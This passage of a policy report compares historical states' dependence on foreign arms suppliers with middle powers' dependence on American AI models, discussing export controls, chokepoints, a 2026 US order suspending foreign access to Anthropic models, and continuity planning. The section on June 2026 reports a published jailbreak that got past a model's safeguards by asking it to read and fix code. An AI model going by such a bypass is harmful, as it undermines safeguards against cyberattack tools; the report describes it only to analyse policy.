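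The United States also has programmes for wider groups of countries. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote complete export packages of American chips, cloud services and models. Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on secure supply chains for AI, covers minerals, chips, computing and models. By September 2026 it had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union.

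Joining Pax Silica may limit a state's other choices. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) discusses a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August. Under the draft, recipients could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan had joined alongside Pax Silica. But the draft did not name China, and Brookings points out that the wording could also cover a joint project by, say, Japan and Europe. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent, so the draft shows what some officials wanted rather than settled policy.

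A state is still better off with two possible suppliers than with one. Chinese open-weight models give American companies a reason to offer good terms, much as the possibility of an agreement with Russia helped Japan in 1901. American companies also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that this makes cutting off customers expensive. But the Ottoman experience suggests that competition between suppliers helps least where their interests are the same. The United States and China both want to keep the right to restrict exports, and neither gains by giving it up first.

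The treaty powers shared every concession through their most-favoured-nation clauses. States that depend on American AI could form a group and do the same, with each member asking for a clause that gives it any better terms of access the United States later grants to another. The United States would then find it harder to reward them one at a time.

### What a guarantee of access would need

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that ordinary subscriptions are too unstable for something a whole economy relies on, and that governments should negotiate framework agreements instead. A supplier may raise its prices, so the agreement should leave the customer able to switch models. A supplier may also ration computing power during a shortage, so the customer needs services hosted by several companies in several countries. Leicht thinks the technology agreement between Britain and the United States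 was a step in the right direction, though it had stalled.

A company's promise can cover prices and shortages, but not an order from its government. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want agreements between governments that publish the criteria for any restriction, require consultation beforehand, exempt allies and provide a remedy if access stops. Consultation may be the easiest of these to secure, because Washington would still make the final decision. Even a week's warning would let a hospital or power company switch to another system in an orderly way.

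Such promises are hard to make fully credible. The United States stopped degrading the civilian signal of its GPS satellites in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite being allied with the United States. A guarantee is more credible if the government that gives it would lose something by breaking it. Britain had such a reason to keep its 1911 tariff promise to Japan, because Japan could withdraw its own concessions in response.

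### Whether a dependent state can use a chokepoint

Several dependent states make things that the American AI industry can't easily do without.

| | What it supplies | What weakens a threat to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which no other company makes | Delivered machines keep working; some key parts come from the United States |
| Taiwan | Most of the world's advanced AI chips, from TSMC | Taiwan relies on American support against China |
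| South Korea | Much of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need | It hosts American troops; the American company Micron also makes this memory |
| Japan | Chip materials, wafers and production equipment | It relies on American protection; customers can look for other sources |

How quickly a cutoff takes effect matters as much as the supplier's market share. A Dutch ban on exporting lithography machines would work slowly, unlike an American order against an online model. Chipmakers could keep using the machines they own, though they would eventually need parts and engineers from ASML. The ban would hurt TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea before it hurt the American government. A South Korean ban on memory exports would work faster, because every new AI chip needs memory and production would slow once stocks ran out. South Korea therefore has perhaps the most usable chokepoint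 of the four, but using it would hurt two of the country's largest companies and risk its main military alliance.

Threats also encourage customers to leave. In 2019 Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The factories kept running, and South Korea found new suppliers and expanded its own production. China had more success in 2025, when it restricted exports of rare earths and the United States eased some of its own measures in the truce that followed. China supplied most of the world's refined rare earths and did not rely on American protection. None of the four states in the table is in that position. The Netherlands has so far used its control of lithography mainly to restrict sales to China, under American pressure.

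Experts disagree about how to use these assets. Leicht wants middle powers to use their bottlenecks aggressively and negotiate together. Brookings warns against using them to exert pressure, because that would invite the confrontation these states need to avoid, and American rules already cover some foreign-made chip equipment that uses American technology. Chatham House recommends trading a specialised capability for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power.

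Offering a trade looks more promising than making a threat. Japan regained legal jurisdiction over foreigners partly by offering them access to its interior, which they wanted, on condition that they accepted Japanese law. South Korea could do something similar in a long-term agreement on memory chips. It would promise steady deliveries, the United States would promise steady access to frontier models, and each would have to give the same notice before stopping.

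## Preparing for a supplier to withdraw

A state can lose access or deliveries that a supplier has promised. In 1914 the Ottoman government had contracts with British yards for two battleships, and a British admiral was advising the Ottoman navy, but Britain took both ships just as the first was about to sail. In June 2026 the American government cut foreign users off from two AI models in one evening. Those users included governments whose access Anthropic had announced less than two weeks earlier.

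### Two battleships in British yards

The Ottomans ordered the battleship *Reşadiye* from Vickers in June 1911. In December 1913 they bought a larger one that Armstrong was building for Brazil, which no longer wanted it. This ship, renamed *Sultan Osman I*, carried fourteen 12-inch guns, more heavy guns than any earlier battleship. The two ships were meant to face Greece in the Aegean and Russia in the Black Sea.

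*Our Dear Reşadiye* (Conlin, 2021) uses the archives of Vickers and several banks to show that the money for the *Sultan Osman* and the *Reşadiye* came from British, French and German lenders and from Vickers itself. The popular account, repeated in History Ireland's *Seizure of the Sultan Osman and Reşadiye*, is that public donations had paid for both ships in full. The *Reşadiye* cost £1.8 million, and interest raised the total to £2.9 million. When Britain took the ship, the Ottomans had paid 36 percent of that total, or about £1 million. The Ottoman Navy League, which collected the donations, raised 3.5 million lira in ten years, while the naval programme of 1910–14 cost more than 9 million. Conlin thinks the League probably paid for none of the large warships.

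In July 1914 Britain led Germany by seven dreadnoughts, the most modern type of battleship. On 28 July Winston Churchill, the minister responsible for the navy, asked his admirals to plan how to acquire the two Ottoman ships. Fromkin's *Churchill and the Turkish Battleships* (2025) describes the legal advice Churchill received. The Attorney-General told him that no statute justified taking the ships, but that the country's welfare might excuse detaining them temporarily. A Foreign Office official advised letting the navy act and afterwards making "such defence of our action to Turkey as we can".

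The Cabinet agreed on 31 July, while Britain was still at peace, and British sailors boarded the *Sultan Osman* the same day. When the Ottoman ambassador asked for an explanation, the Foreign Office told him only that Britain was detaining the ship for the time being.

Britain gained little from the ships. Both joined the main British fleet and fought at Jutland in 1916, where the former *Reşadiye* was the only British battleship that did not fire its main guns. The former *Sultan Osman* fired 144 heavy shells and is not known to have hit anything.

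### Whether the seizure brought the Ottomans into the war

The Ottoman government signed its secret alliance with Germany on 2 August, two days after the Cabinet's decision, but the seizure did not prompt the alliance talks. Enver Pasha, the war minister, had proposed an alliance to the German ambassador on 22 July, six days before Churchill first asked about the ships.

The German navy knew about the alliance treaty, so on 4 August it sent two warships, the battlecruiser *Goeben* and the light cruiser *Breslau*, to Istanbul. They escaped a British pursuit and reached the Dardanelles on 10 August. As a neutral, the Ottoman government should have made the ships leave or interned them. Instead it announced that it had bought them, but the sale was fictitious and the German crews stayed aboard.

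The seizure made this arrangement much easier to defend in public. Many Ottomans believed that Britain had stolen ships they had paid for themselves, so the German ships looked like fair replacements. Conlin argues that ministers knew loans had paid for the seized ships but had let the public think of them as its own property, and so could not sell them to ease the crisis.

Britain still had some hope of keeping the empire neutral. In a telegram of 15 August 1914, Churchill urged Enver to stay out of the war and threatened him with Allied sea power. He also sent a message about compensation, and Louis Mallet, the British ambassador, reported on 18 August that Enver had reacted favourably. But Enver himself had proposed the alliance with Germany, which was already in force, so his reaction is weak evidence that money could have changed his mind.

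Britain also took warships it was building for Greece, Norway, Chile, Argentina and Brazil, according to Conlin, and none of these countries joined Germany. Unlike them, the Ottomans had a treaty with Germany and a war minister who wanted to fight. The seizure of the Ottoman ships therefore did not cause the alliance, and it probably was not enough to bring the Ottomans into the war. But it helped Germany place a powerful ship with a German crew at Istanbul, and that ship led the attack on Russian ports in October.

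### What China could not replace in 1894–95

China had learned in 1884 that a supplier could hold back finished ships, when Germany kept two battleships it had built for China until the war with France was over. Ten years later, at war with Japan, China had the battleships but could not replace the five ships it lost at the Yalu. Its own yards were too slow, and neutral countries' laws stopped their yards from delivering warships to either side. The same rules hurt Japan when Britain detained a new Japanese gunboat at Aden on its way from the builder.

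Repairs were as serious a problem as replacement. In November 1894 the battleship *Zhenyuan* hit a rock while entering the harbour at Weihaiwei. The only dock in northern China large enough for it was at Port Arthur, which the Japanese army captured that month. Divers and workmen patched the hull in the harbour, but the ship was no longer fit for battle at sea. Japan captured it in February 1895 and added it to its own navy.

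China had bought strong ships but had only one dock for them and too few explosive shells. It could not get another dock or more shells during the war, even though no supplier had turned against it.

### Nineteen days in June 2026

Anthropic at first withheld Mythos, its most advanced model, from the general public because the model could find and exploit software flaws. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) reports that the company then extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The American order came less than two weeks later.

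On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a more limited model for the public. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a well-known user published a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, on 10 June. The company received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening but kept its older models running. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that an American official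 confirmed the government had sent the letter, but the government did not publish it.

Accounts of the reason differ. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific concern, but that officials seemed worried about a jailbreak that consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration the company had seen, the jailbreak found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the jailbreak was more serious and exposed the model's ability to find unknown flaws and write working attacks. A Reuters story in the South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), gives a broader motive, the fear that military intelligence services in China or Russia would misuse such models.

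Anthropic had an interest in making the jailbreak look minor, and the government published no evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how dangerous it was. Whatever the danger, barring foreigners would have reduced the number of people who could use the jailbreak but would not have repaired the safeguards.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions. It also exempted the company's foreign employees. Four days later it withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown. *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, another Reuters story, published in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government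 on future releases, and report malicious activity.

Some foreign customers could not use Mythos even though its export was permitted. The law firm CMS, writing after 6 July, cited a Reuters report that many large British banks were still waiting for access because of American restrictions.

### Allied reactions and later rules

Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one. White House officials signalled there was "zero chance" of it (Koopman, 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). Britain had more claim to special treatment than most countries, since its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

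In July a British House of Commons committee found that the government had no coherent framework for technological sovereignty. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026) quotes the committee's warning that Britain could be "cut off at the whim of its partners". The committee also cited OpenAI's delay of the full release of GPT-5.6 at the American government's request. The Commerce Department cleared the model on 9 July, twelve days after the restriction began.

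The American government has since relied more on controlling models before release. An executive order of June 2026 created a standing process for reviewing frontier models before their public release. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced systems. This kind of control disrupts a dependent state less than a shutdown does, because nobody has built anything on a model that was never released abroad. It may also last longer, since no cut-off customers are demanding their service back.

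Governments have also become less certain of being able to test foreign models before release. Kelly (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, that the two companies would not give the British institute their new models to test. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. A government that plans to judge new models through its own institute therefore also needs a way to test them after release.

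### The two withdrawals compared

| | August 1914 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer lost | Two nearly finished battleships | Two running models, one of them three days old |
| Who made the decision | British Cabinet | American Commerce Department |
| Reason | Britain wanted the ships for a war with Germany | Fear that foreigners would misuse the models |
| Warning | None | None |
| Legal ground | No statute | Export-control law, applied in a new way |
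| Who else was affected | Several other foreign buyers | All users, including Americans |
| Replacement | Two German ships with German crews | Older Anthropic models and rival companies' models |
| Outcome | Britain kept the ships | Access began to return after nineteen days |

Britain gained a battleship when it took the *Sultan Osman*, and it had no reason to return the ship during the war. The American government, by contrast, gained no extra capability by disabling Fable. The shutdown also cost an American company revenue and left American customers without the model, which gave the government reasons to end it quickly. Those reasons would have been weaker if Anthropic had been able to block only foreign users.

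Like battleships, the chips that run a model are something the supplier may need for itself in a war. If computing power ran short in a crisis, the American government could want data centres to serve its own agencies first, and foreign customers might have to wait until the crisis was over. The quick return of access in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a war.

The Ottoman navy also lost more capability than most of Anthropic's customers did. Without its two battleships, it had no dreadnoughts. Most of Anthropic's customers could switch to a slightly weaker model the same evening, although Woodward and Rogoyski report that work at some businesses stopped halfway through. The harm would have been greater if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, or those of several companies.

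A replacement supplier can create a new dependence. The Ottomans replaced British-built ships with German ones that their own officers did not control, and within three months the German admiral had used them to start a war. A government that lost American models could be tempted by a Chinese company offering a complete service run by the company's engineers. The government would keep more control by downloading a Chinese open-weight model and running it with local staff.

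### When companies hold back knowledge

On 5 December 2026 the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported that the two companies had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and software updates. In their view, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the American government and restricted access to the findings, thus withholding knowledge rather than a model. They were also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

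The US National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic in the days before the joint statement to pause the research and leave any further work to a small team in contact with the agency, according to a *New York Times* story relayed by the news site Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The joint statement did not announce a pause.

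Not being shown the cryptographic findings is harder for a dependent state to prepare for than a shutdown. When a model stops working, its users notice at once and can measure what they have lost, but a government that has not seen the findings cannot tell which of its systems are exposed. A model on its own computers would help only if it could find the weaknesses described in those findings.

But secrecy also protects the dependent state for a while. If the companies published everything, attackers would learn of the weaknesses before most governments could replace the affected systems. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (December 2026), argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay with a few companies or inside one country. If that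 is right, the best use of the delay is to warn other governments privately so they have time to make repairs.

A government can prepare without knowing the findings. It can list which encryption methods protect which systems and buy equipment that can change methods through a software update. It also needs a few cryptographers of its own who can judge a warning and decide what to replace first.

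### The British attempt to estimate the cost

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Britain's Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent review of what a loss of access would cost and expected it to finish within weeks, according to *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), a post by Lumenova AI, which sells AI-governance software. The post's title includes the claim that Britain "quantifies" the risk, but the Cabinet Office had only asked for an estimate, and the post's summary of the story contains no figure.

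The review's questions are still useful. The economic question was what British firms would lose if competitors elsewhere could use a new model even a few weeks before them. The security question was whether foreign users of such a model could find and exploit flaws in British systems before anyone fixed them.

For most of June 2026 neither problem fully arose, because Anthropic had shut off Americans as well. But from 26 June more than 100 American organisations could use Mythos while British ones could not, and many large British banks were still waiting after the controls ended. That is closer to the situation the review was meant to examine. An estimate based on the whole nineteen days could understate the harm of an order the supplier could apply to foreigners alone.

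### A continuity procedure

Governments already plan for power cuts and floods. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026) recommends similar preparation for AI, with an audit of which work depends on a model, what could replace it, how long switching would take and what the contract terms are. A security agency could turn this audit into five steps.

1. **List the tasks.** The agency records every security task that uses a foreign model, including models hidden inside products it buys from other companies. Each task needs a named person who is responsible for keeping it going.
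2. **Rank them by harm.** For each task, staff estimate what a day without the model would cost, and how soon the damage would start. A delay in translating reports may do little harm for a week, while a delay in sorting attack warnings can matter within an hour.
3. **Keep weights and hardware at home.** The agency downloads a suitable open-weight model in advance, checks its licence and runs it on machines under national control.
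4. **Rehearse the switch.** On a day that most staff do not know about beforehand, the agency blocks the foreign service and moves the work to its fallback.
5. **Measure the loss.** Staff give both models the same past cases, for which they already know the right answers, and compare the results.

For the third step, a data centre inside the country may not be enough. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* estimates that Britain hosts around 4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 percent. So roughly one-fortieth of the capacity in Britain would be safe from a foreign owner's decision.

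The fifth step lets an agency measure for itself the gap between the best models and cheap or open alternatives on each task. Winter-Levy and colleagues call this gap the "frontier premium".

### A worked example

Suppose a national cyber agency uses a foreign model for four tasks. The agency has estimated its daily loss if it had no model, and has learned from a rehearsal how much of the work its fallback can do. All numbers below are hypothetical.

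| Task | Daily loss with no model | Share the fallback can do | Daily loss avoided | Servers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting attack warnings | €200,000 | 85% | €170,000 | 4 |
| Checking software for newly reported flaws | €120,000 | 60% | €72,000 | 3 |
| Testing networks for weaknesses | €30,000 | 40% | €12,000 | 6 |
| Translating and drafting reports | €10,000 | 90% | €9,000 | 1 |
| Total | €360,000 | | €263,000 | 14 |

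The agency can afford eight servers. Network testing ranks third by harm, but it needs six servers and the fallback does it badly. If the agency leaves it out, the eight servers can cover the other three tasks and avoid €251,000 of loss a day, about 95 percent of what fourteen servers would avoid. The remaining loss is €109,000 a day.

Now suppose the foreign service stops for nineteen days, as Fable did, and the agency cannot use any other foreign model.

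- **No fallback:** 19 × €360,000 = €6.84 million
- **A fallback that takes five days to start:** 5 × €360,000 + 14 × €109,000 = €3.33 million
- **A rehearsed fallback that takes one day to start:** 1 × €360,000 + 18 × €109,000 = €2.32 million

Rehearsing saves about €1 million without any extra servers. The whole arrangement saves about €4.5 million per outage, or about €900,000 a year if the agency expects one such outage every five years. If the servers and staff cost more than that, the agency needs another reason to keep them, such as daily use for confidential work that it would not send abroad.

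The calculation assumes that a fallback doing 85 percent of the work prevents 85 percent of the loss. That may be wrong for attack warnings, where a single missed case can cause most of the damage. The agency could check by counting how many of the worst past attacks each model caught. Losses may also grow during a long outage, as attackers get newer models while the fallback stays the same. A plan that works for nineteen days would therefore need a separate estimate for a year-long cutoff, including spare parts for the servers.

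The agency should also test the foreign service again before moving work back to it. Fable returned to foreign users in July with tighter safeguards, so it could have refused defenders' requests that it had accepted in early June.

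## What decided who kept autonomy

Historians and economists have offered at least seven explanations for why Japan kept its autonomy while China and the Ottoman Empire lost much of theirs. Most fit Japan and China well, partly because scholars devised several of them to compare those two countries, so the Ottoman Empire is a harder test.

| Explanation | Prediction for Japan | Prediction for China | Prediction for the Ottoman Empire | Main difficulty |
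|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early recognition of the gap | Saw it within years, so keeps autonomy | Took decades, so loses it | Saw it first, so should do best | The Ottomans lost control of revenue anyway |
| Size and number of fronts | Compact, so unites and reforms | Large, so divides authority | Large, so should also divide | The Ottoman government centralized |
| Central taxation | High, so can pay for reform | Low, so cannot | Low but rising, so should recover | Ottoman creditors gained control while revenue rose |
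| Technical learning | Broad, so replaces foreign makers | Confined to a few places, so keeps buying | Early but shrinking, so keeps buying | China's yards were ahead of Japan's for years |
| Foreign debt | Little before 1897, so keeps control | Little before 1895, so keeps control until then | Heavy from the 1850s, so loses control | Japan borrowed heavily in 1904–05 and kept control |
| Treaty limits | Bound, so should lose autonomy | Bound, so loses it | Bound, so loses it | Japan escaped |
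| Foreign pressure | Light after 1864, so has time to reform | Heavy and repeated, so lacks time | Almost constant, so lacks time | China and the Ottomans also had long periods of peace |

### Explanations that start at home

Early recognition is the weakest of the seven. Selim III was drilling infantry in the European manner sixty years before Perry reached Japan. Opinion in China and Japan also differed less than is usually claimed. *Why Did Japan Succeed and China Fail*, an essay for teachers from the Association for Asian Studies, notes that at first some people in both countries dismissed the Western threat and others wanted to fight it. Both countries also had people who wanted to adopt Western technology, and some who wanted Western institutions too. The essay argues that the real difference was Japan's success in building a centralized state.

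Japan's own history supports this view. Smith judges that Japan's military reforms between 1853 and 1868 were no more effective than China's in the 1860s and early 1870s. After 1868 Japan had the same population and could buy the same foreign weapons, but within a few years it had a government that could tax and conscript throughout the country. The comparison is imperfect because the shogunate had only fifteen years and spent the last few fighting its rivals.

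Central taxation explains the Ottoman case only if revenue is measured against commitments. The treasury collected more over the century, but spending on wars and interest grew faster. The size-and-fronts model fits the Ottomans less well, because it predicts that a large empire with several enemies will divide authority. Size could also protect a country. Koyama and colleagues mention that China and the Soviet Union could draw invaders far from their bases in the Second World War.

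Differences in technical learning explain little about who kept autonomy before the 1880s. Elman's *Naval Warfare and the Refraction of China's Self-Strengthening Reforms* (2004) reports that until then, Europeans and Japanese generally considered the Jiangnan Arsenal and the Fuzhou yard more advanced than Yokosuka. Japan even learned from China. In 1872 the diplomat Yanagihara Sakimitsu bought twelve scientific and technical works from Jiangnan, and the Japanese government kept buying the arsenal's books until 1877. Japan's advantage in learning came later, which agrees with the finding that technical books helped its exports only from the 1890s.

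Debt explains how a state lost control better than it explains why. The Ottomans fell into debt through budget deficits and China through military defeat, while Japan collected enough tax to service war loans larger than China's indemnity loans. Treaty limits cannot explain the difference in outcomes, since all three states started with them.

### How much time each state had

China may have faced stronger pressure than Japan because it was closer to Europe's Asian colonies and had a larger market. Japan fought no foreign power between the bombardments of 1863–64 and its war with China in 1894, which gave it thirty years to reform.

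China had 24 years without a war against a European power, from 1860 to 1884, and the Ottomans had 21, from 1856 to 1877. China spent much of that time fighting rebels and reconquering Xinjiang, and the Ottoman government spent its years of peace borrowing. Japan's peace was six to nine years longer, too small a difference to explain such different results. What each government could do with the time mattered more, and that depended on how much of the country it controlled.

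### Egypt, Siam, Ethiopia and Korea

Egypt had almost everything that the domestic explanations require. Muhammad Ali became its Ottoman governor in 1805. Fahmy recounts in *The era of Muhammad ‘Ali Pasha, 1805-1848* that he ended the power of the Mamluks, the old military caste, and created an elite loyal to himself. *Did Muhammad Ali Foster Industrialization in Early 19th Century Egypt?* describes how the state paid for his factories and irrigation canals by buying cotton and wheat from farmers at low prices and selling them abroad at much higher ones. The state also supplied cheap cotton to its own textile mills and kept out competing foreign goods. His army grew from roughly 4,000 to 130,000 men in a little over a decade, according to Lost Futures' blog post *Egypt's Forgotten Industrial Revolution*.

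That army defeated the sultan's forces and marched deep into Anatolia before European diplomats stopped it. It lost Syria in 1840. A settlement the next year made Muhammad Ali's governorship hereditary but limited his army to 18,000 men, and in 1842 Britain made him apply the 1838 trade convention, which banned monopolies. Many of his factories were already losing money by then, and he had closed some to cut costs. The European powers destroyed his military position, but they probably only hastened the end of his industry. His successors borrowed heavily, and Britain occupied Egypt in 1882.

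Siam, now Thailand, kept its independence with little industry beyond rice mills and sawmills. It lay between British Burma and French Indochina, and in 1896 Britain and France agreed that neither would send troops into its central river basin. King Chulalongkorn, who reigned from 1868 to 1910, replaced hereditary provincial rulers with salaried officials, brought provincial taxes under his treasury and took no foreign loan until 1905. Siam still gave up large territories to France and Britain, and it did not recover full control of its courts and tariffs until the 1930s.

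Ethiopia had even less industry. In March 1896 Emperor Menelik II destroyed an Italian army at Adwa with a much larger force that carried mostly imported rifles, thousands of them from Italy. Italy then recognised Ethiopia's full independence. But Ethiopia still depended on imported weapons in 1935, and Britain and France refused to license arms sales to it in the months before Italy invaded again. Italy used aircraft and poison gas and conquered the country in 1936. Imported weapons had been enough in 1896, when several countries would sell them and the technological gap was narrow.

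Korea began its most ambitious reforms in 1894, after Japanese troops had seized the royal palace. The new government abolished hereditary status and the old civil service examinations, and tried to put all taxes under one ministry. Because of the palace seizure, many Koreans saw the reforms as Japan's. Japan then defeated Russia, Korea's other possible protector, while Britain and the United States accepted Japanese control. Japan imposed a protectorate in 1905 and annexed Korea in 1910.

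Haym and Motin limit their theory of reform to countries large enough to become great powers. For a minor state such as Korea, they suggest, costly reforms may add too little security to be worthwhile. Siam is evidence against this, because central control of taxes helped it avoid the debts that gave foreigners leverage over Egypt. Siam also had two powerful neighbours that each preferred a buffer to a common border, whereas Korea after 1905 faced only Japan.

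Rivalry between the great powers explains much about which weaker states survived, but less about how much those states could decide for themselves. Siam survived with foreign courts and a restricted tariff, and the Ottoman Empire survived for decades with foreign creditors collecting its taxes. To regain control of its courts, tariffs and taxes by negotiation, a state also had to be able to reform its own courts and finances.

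### How victory widened Japan's lead

Before the war of 1894–95, China and Japan looked more evenly matched than they did afterwards. Most foreign newspapers expected China to win. Elman counts about 65 large Chinese ships and 43 torpedo boats, against 32 Japanese warships and 23 torpedo boats. These totals exaggerate China's strength, because its ships belonged to four separate fleets and most never fought Japan. About 10 percent of Chinese shots hit at the Yalu, compared with about 15 percent from Japan's quick-firing guns. According to research by Allen Fung that Elman summarizes, China's land troops were well equipped early in the war but lost because the Japanese were better trained and outnumbered them in the major battles.

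Japan's lead in finance was clearer. When the government offered 30 million yen of war bonds in August 1894, subscribers applied for about 77 million. *Indemnity Consideration in Japanese Financial Policy After Sino-Japanese War of 1894-95* (Nagaoka, 1981), which gives these figures, also describes how officials pressed bankers and wealthy people to subscribe as a patriotic duty. Even so, Japan had enough domestic savings to pay for much of the war before any money came from China.

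The indemnity then made the two countries much less equal. By Nagaoka's figures, Japan spent it as follows:

| Use of the indemnity | Million yen |
|---|---|
| Expanding the navy | 139.3 |
| Expanding the army | 56.8 |
| Costs of the war | 82.2 |
| Fund for warships and torpedo boats | 30.0 |
| Imperial household | 20.0 |
| Administration of Taiwan | 12.0 |
| Education fund | 10.0 |
| Disaster fund | 10.0 |
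| State steelworks | 0.6 |
| Total | 360.8 |

The money for naval expansion alone would have bought about sixteen battleships at the price of the *Mikasa*. The indemnity helped finance the building programme that produced four of the six battleships Japan had in 1904. Huang points out that the peace treaty also let Japan run factories in Chinese cities, a right the other treaty powers gained through their most-favoured-nation clauses.

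The indemnity from Japan's victory in 1895 paid for part of its victory in 1905, so treating the two as separate proofs of better Japanese institutions counts some of the same evidence twice. If China had won at the Yalu, perhaps with newer guns and better shells, Japan rather than China might have had to borrow to pay an indemnity.

Japan had abolished the domains, created a national land tax and signed its new treaty with Britain before the war began, so not all of its success depended on the war. If it had lost, it would probably still have had stronger tax administration than China, but it might have had to pledge its tax revenue to foreign lenders.

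### Success, failure and the date on which the story ends

Smith discusses Paul Cohen's objection to measuring China against Japan. Cohen also argued that both countries compare fairly well with the rest of the world in this period. Smith replies that modernization is still a race, above all in military affairs.

Elman goes further and argues that the defeat of 1895 changed how people remembered the previous thirty years. In 1880, for example, John Fryer, who led the Jiangnan translators, did not believe English would become a universal language. But in 1895, while Chinese readers were buying his translations faster than printers could produce them, he wrote that the decay of the Chinese language was inevitable. Reformers who wanted deeper political change also had reason to describe the earlier programme as a complete failure.

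Recent popular histories have begun to reflect this research. The China Project's *China's 'southern disaster'* (2023) calls the contrast between an eager Japan and a China that rejected change a persistent myth. But it also says the French attack of 1884, which sank nine of eleven Chinese ships at Fuzhou, left both the yard and self-strengthening in ruin. This overstates the damage, since the yard launched its armoured ship *Pingyuan* four years later and another ship in each of 1891, 1892 and 1895.

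The revisionists' evidence shows that China could learn modern technology, but not that it was as ready for war as Japan. Predictions in the foreign press show only what observers believed, and some were based just on the number of ships. Elman also emphasizes China's divided command, untrained crews and shortage of shells. These findings suggest that the explanation lies less in Chinese attitudes towards science than in how the state was organised and financed.

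The historian Zafer Toprak makes a similar argument about the Ottomans. According to Esenbel's *Editor's introduction*, he rejects the idea that military and political decline also brought economic decline, and sees an economy that was joining the European one and laying some foundations for the Turkish republic. This is compatible with a loss of autonomy, because an economy can grow while foreign creditors collect part of its taxes, and both happened in the Ottoman Empire.

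The verdict also depends on the date chosen. In 1914 Japan looks clearly ahead. By 1929 both Turkey and China had recovered tariff autonomy, and Turkey had no foreign courts. American forces occupied Japan in 1945, and their officers soon drafted a new constitution for it. Ward and Rustow's study of Japan and Turkey placed Turkey about forty years behind Japan and dated Turkey's main political change to between 1908 and 1928. On that view, Turkey modernized late, and only after the empire that had started the reforms was gone.

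### What Japan's success cost

Some Japanese politicians wanted to spend the indemnity on universities and public buildings. Okuma Shigenobu, the former foreign minister, warned that a single payment could not cover the permanent cost of more soldiers and warships. Business groups asked the government to repay its war bonds. The government instead put more than half of the money into expanding the army and navy, and less than 3 percent into the education fund.

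Okuma was right about the permanent cost. Planned spending in the 1896 budget was 42 percent higher than the year before. To help pay for it, the government introduced a national business tax and a registration tax, raised the tax on sake and created a tobacco monopoly. It left the land tax alone at first because it feared opposition from the party that supported the government. In 1898 it raised that tax too, from 2.5 to 3.3 percent of land value. The war with Russia then killed more than 80,000 Japanese. When the peace treaty brought no indemnity, crowds in Tokyo attacked police stations and the government declared martial law.

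People outside Japan suffered more than people in Japan did. Japan took Taiwan in 1895 against armed resistance that lasted for years, and its officials reported killing almost 12,000 people they called bandits between 1898 and 1902. In Korea, Japanese forces killed more than 17,000 insurgents between 1907 and 1911, by Japan's own count. Colonial governments later tried to replace Korea's language and culture with Japan's, according to New World Encyclopedia's *First Sino-Japanese War*.

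Japan did not need to end Korea's autonomy to secure its own. By the time it annexed Korea in 1910, it had already defeated Russia, ended foreign jurisdiction and given notice that it would recover control of its tariff. Japan's leaders argued that they needed Korea for defence, because Russia might otherwise use it as a base. That fear was reasonable in the 1890s, but it is a poor justification for annexation in 1910.

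### Which kinds of dependence a state could reverse

Seven states are too few to rank seven causes, which could combine in 128 ways even if each were simply present or absent. The states also affected each other, so they can't be treated statistically as separate experiments. Japan's victory weakened China and removed Korea's protector, and the convention that Britain signed with the sultan also bound Egypt.

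The explanation that survives best combines control of revenue, central authority and foreign pressure. A state could reverse its dependence on foreign weapons, experts and treaties if it met three conditions:

- It controlled its important taxes.
- Its orders were obeyed across its territory.
- No stronger power was determined to stop it.

Japan met all three conditions and reversed all three kinds of dependence, though this took until 1911. Siam met them less securely and regained control of its courts and tariff more slowly. Egypt under Muhammad Ali and Korea both failed to meet the third. China had little foreign debt before 1895, but Beijing could not make the provinces pay for a national navy. Meeting the conditions made a reversal possible but did not guarantee one. For example, Ethiopia stayed independent for forty years after Adwa but never built an arms industry.

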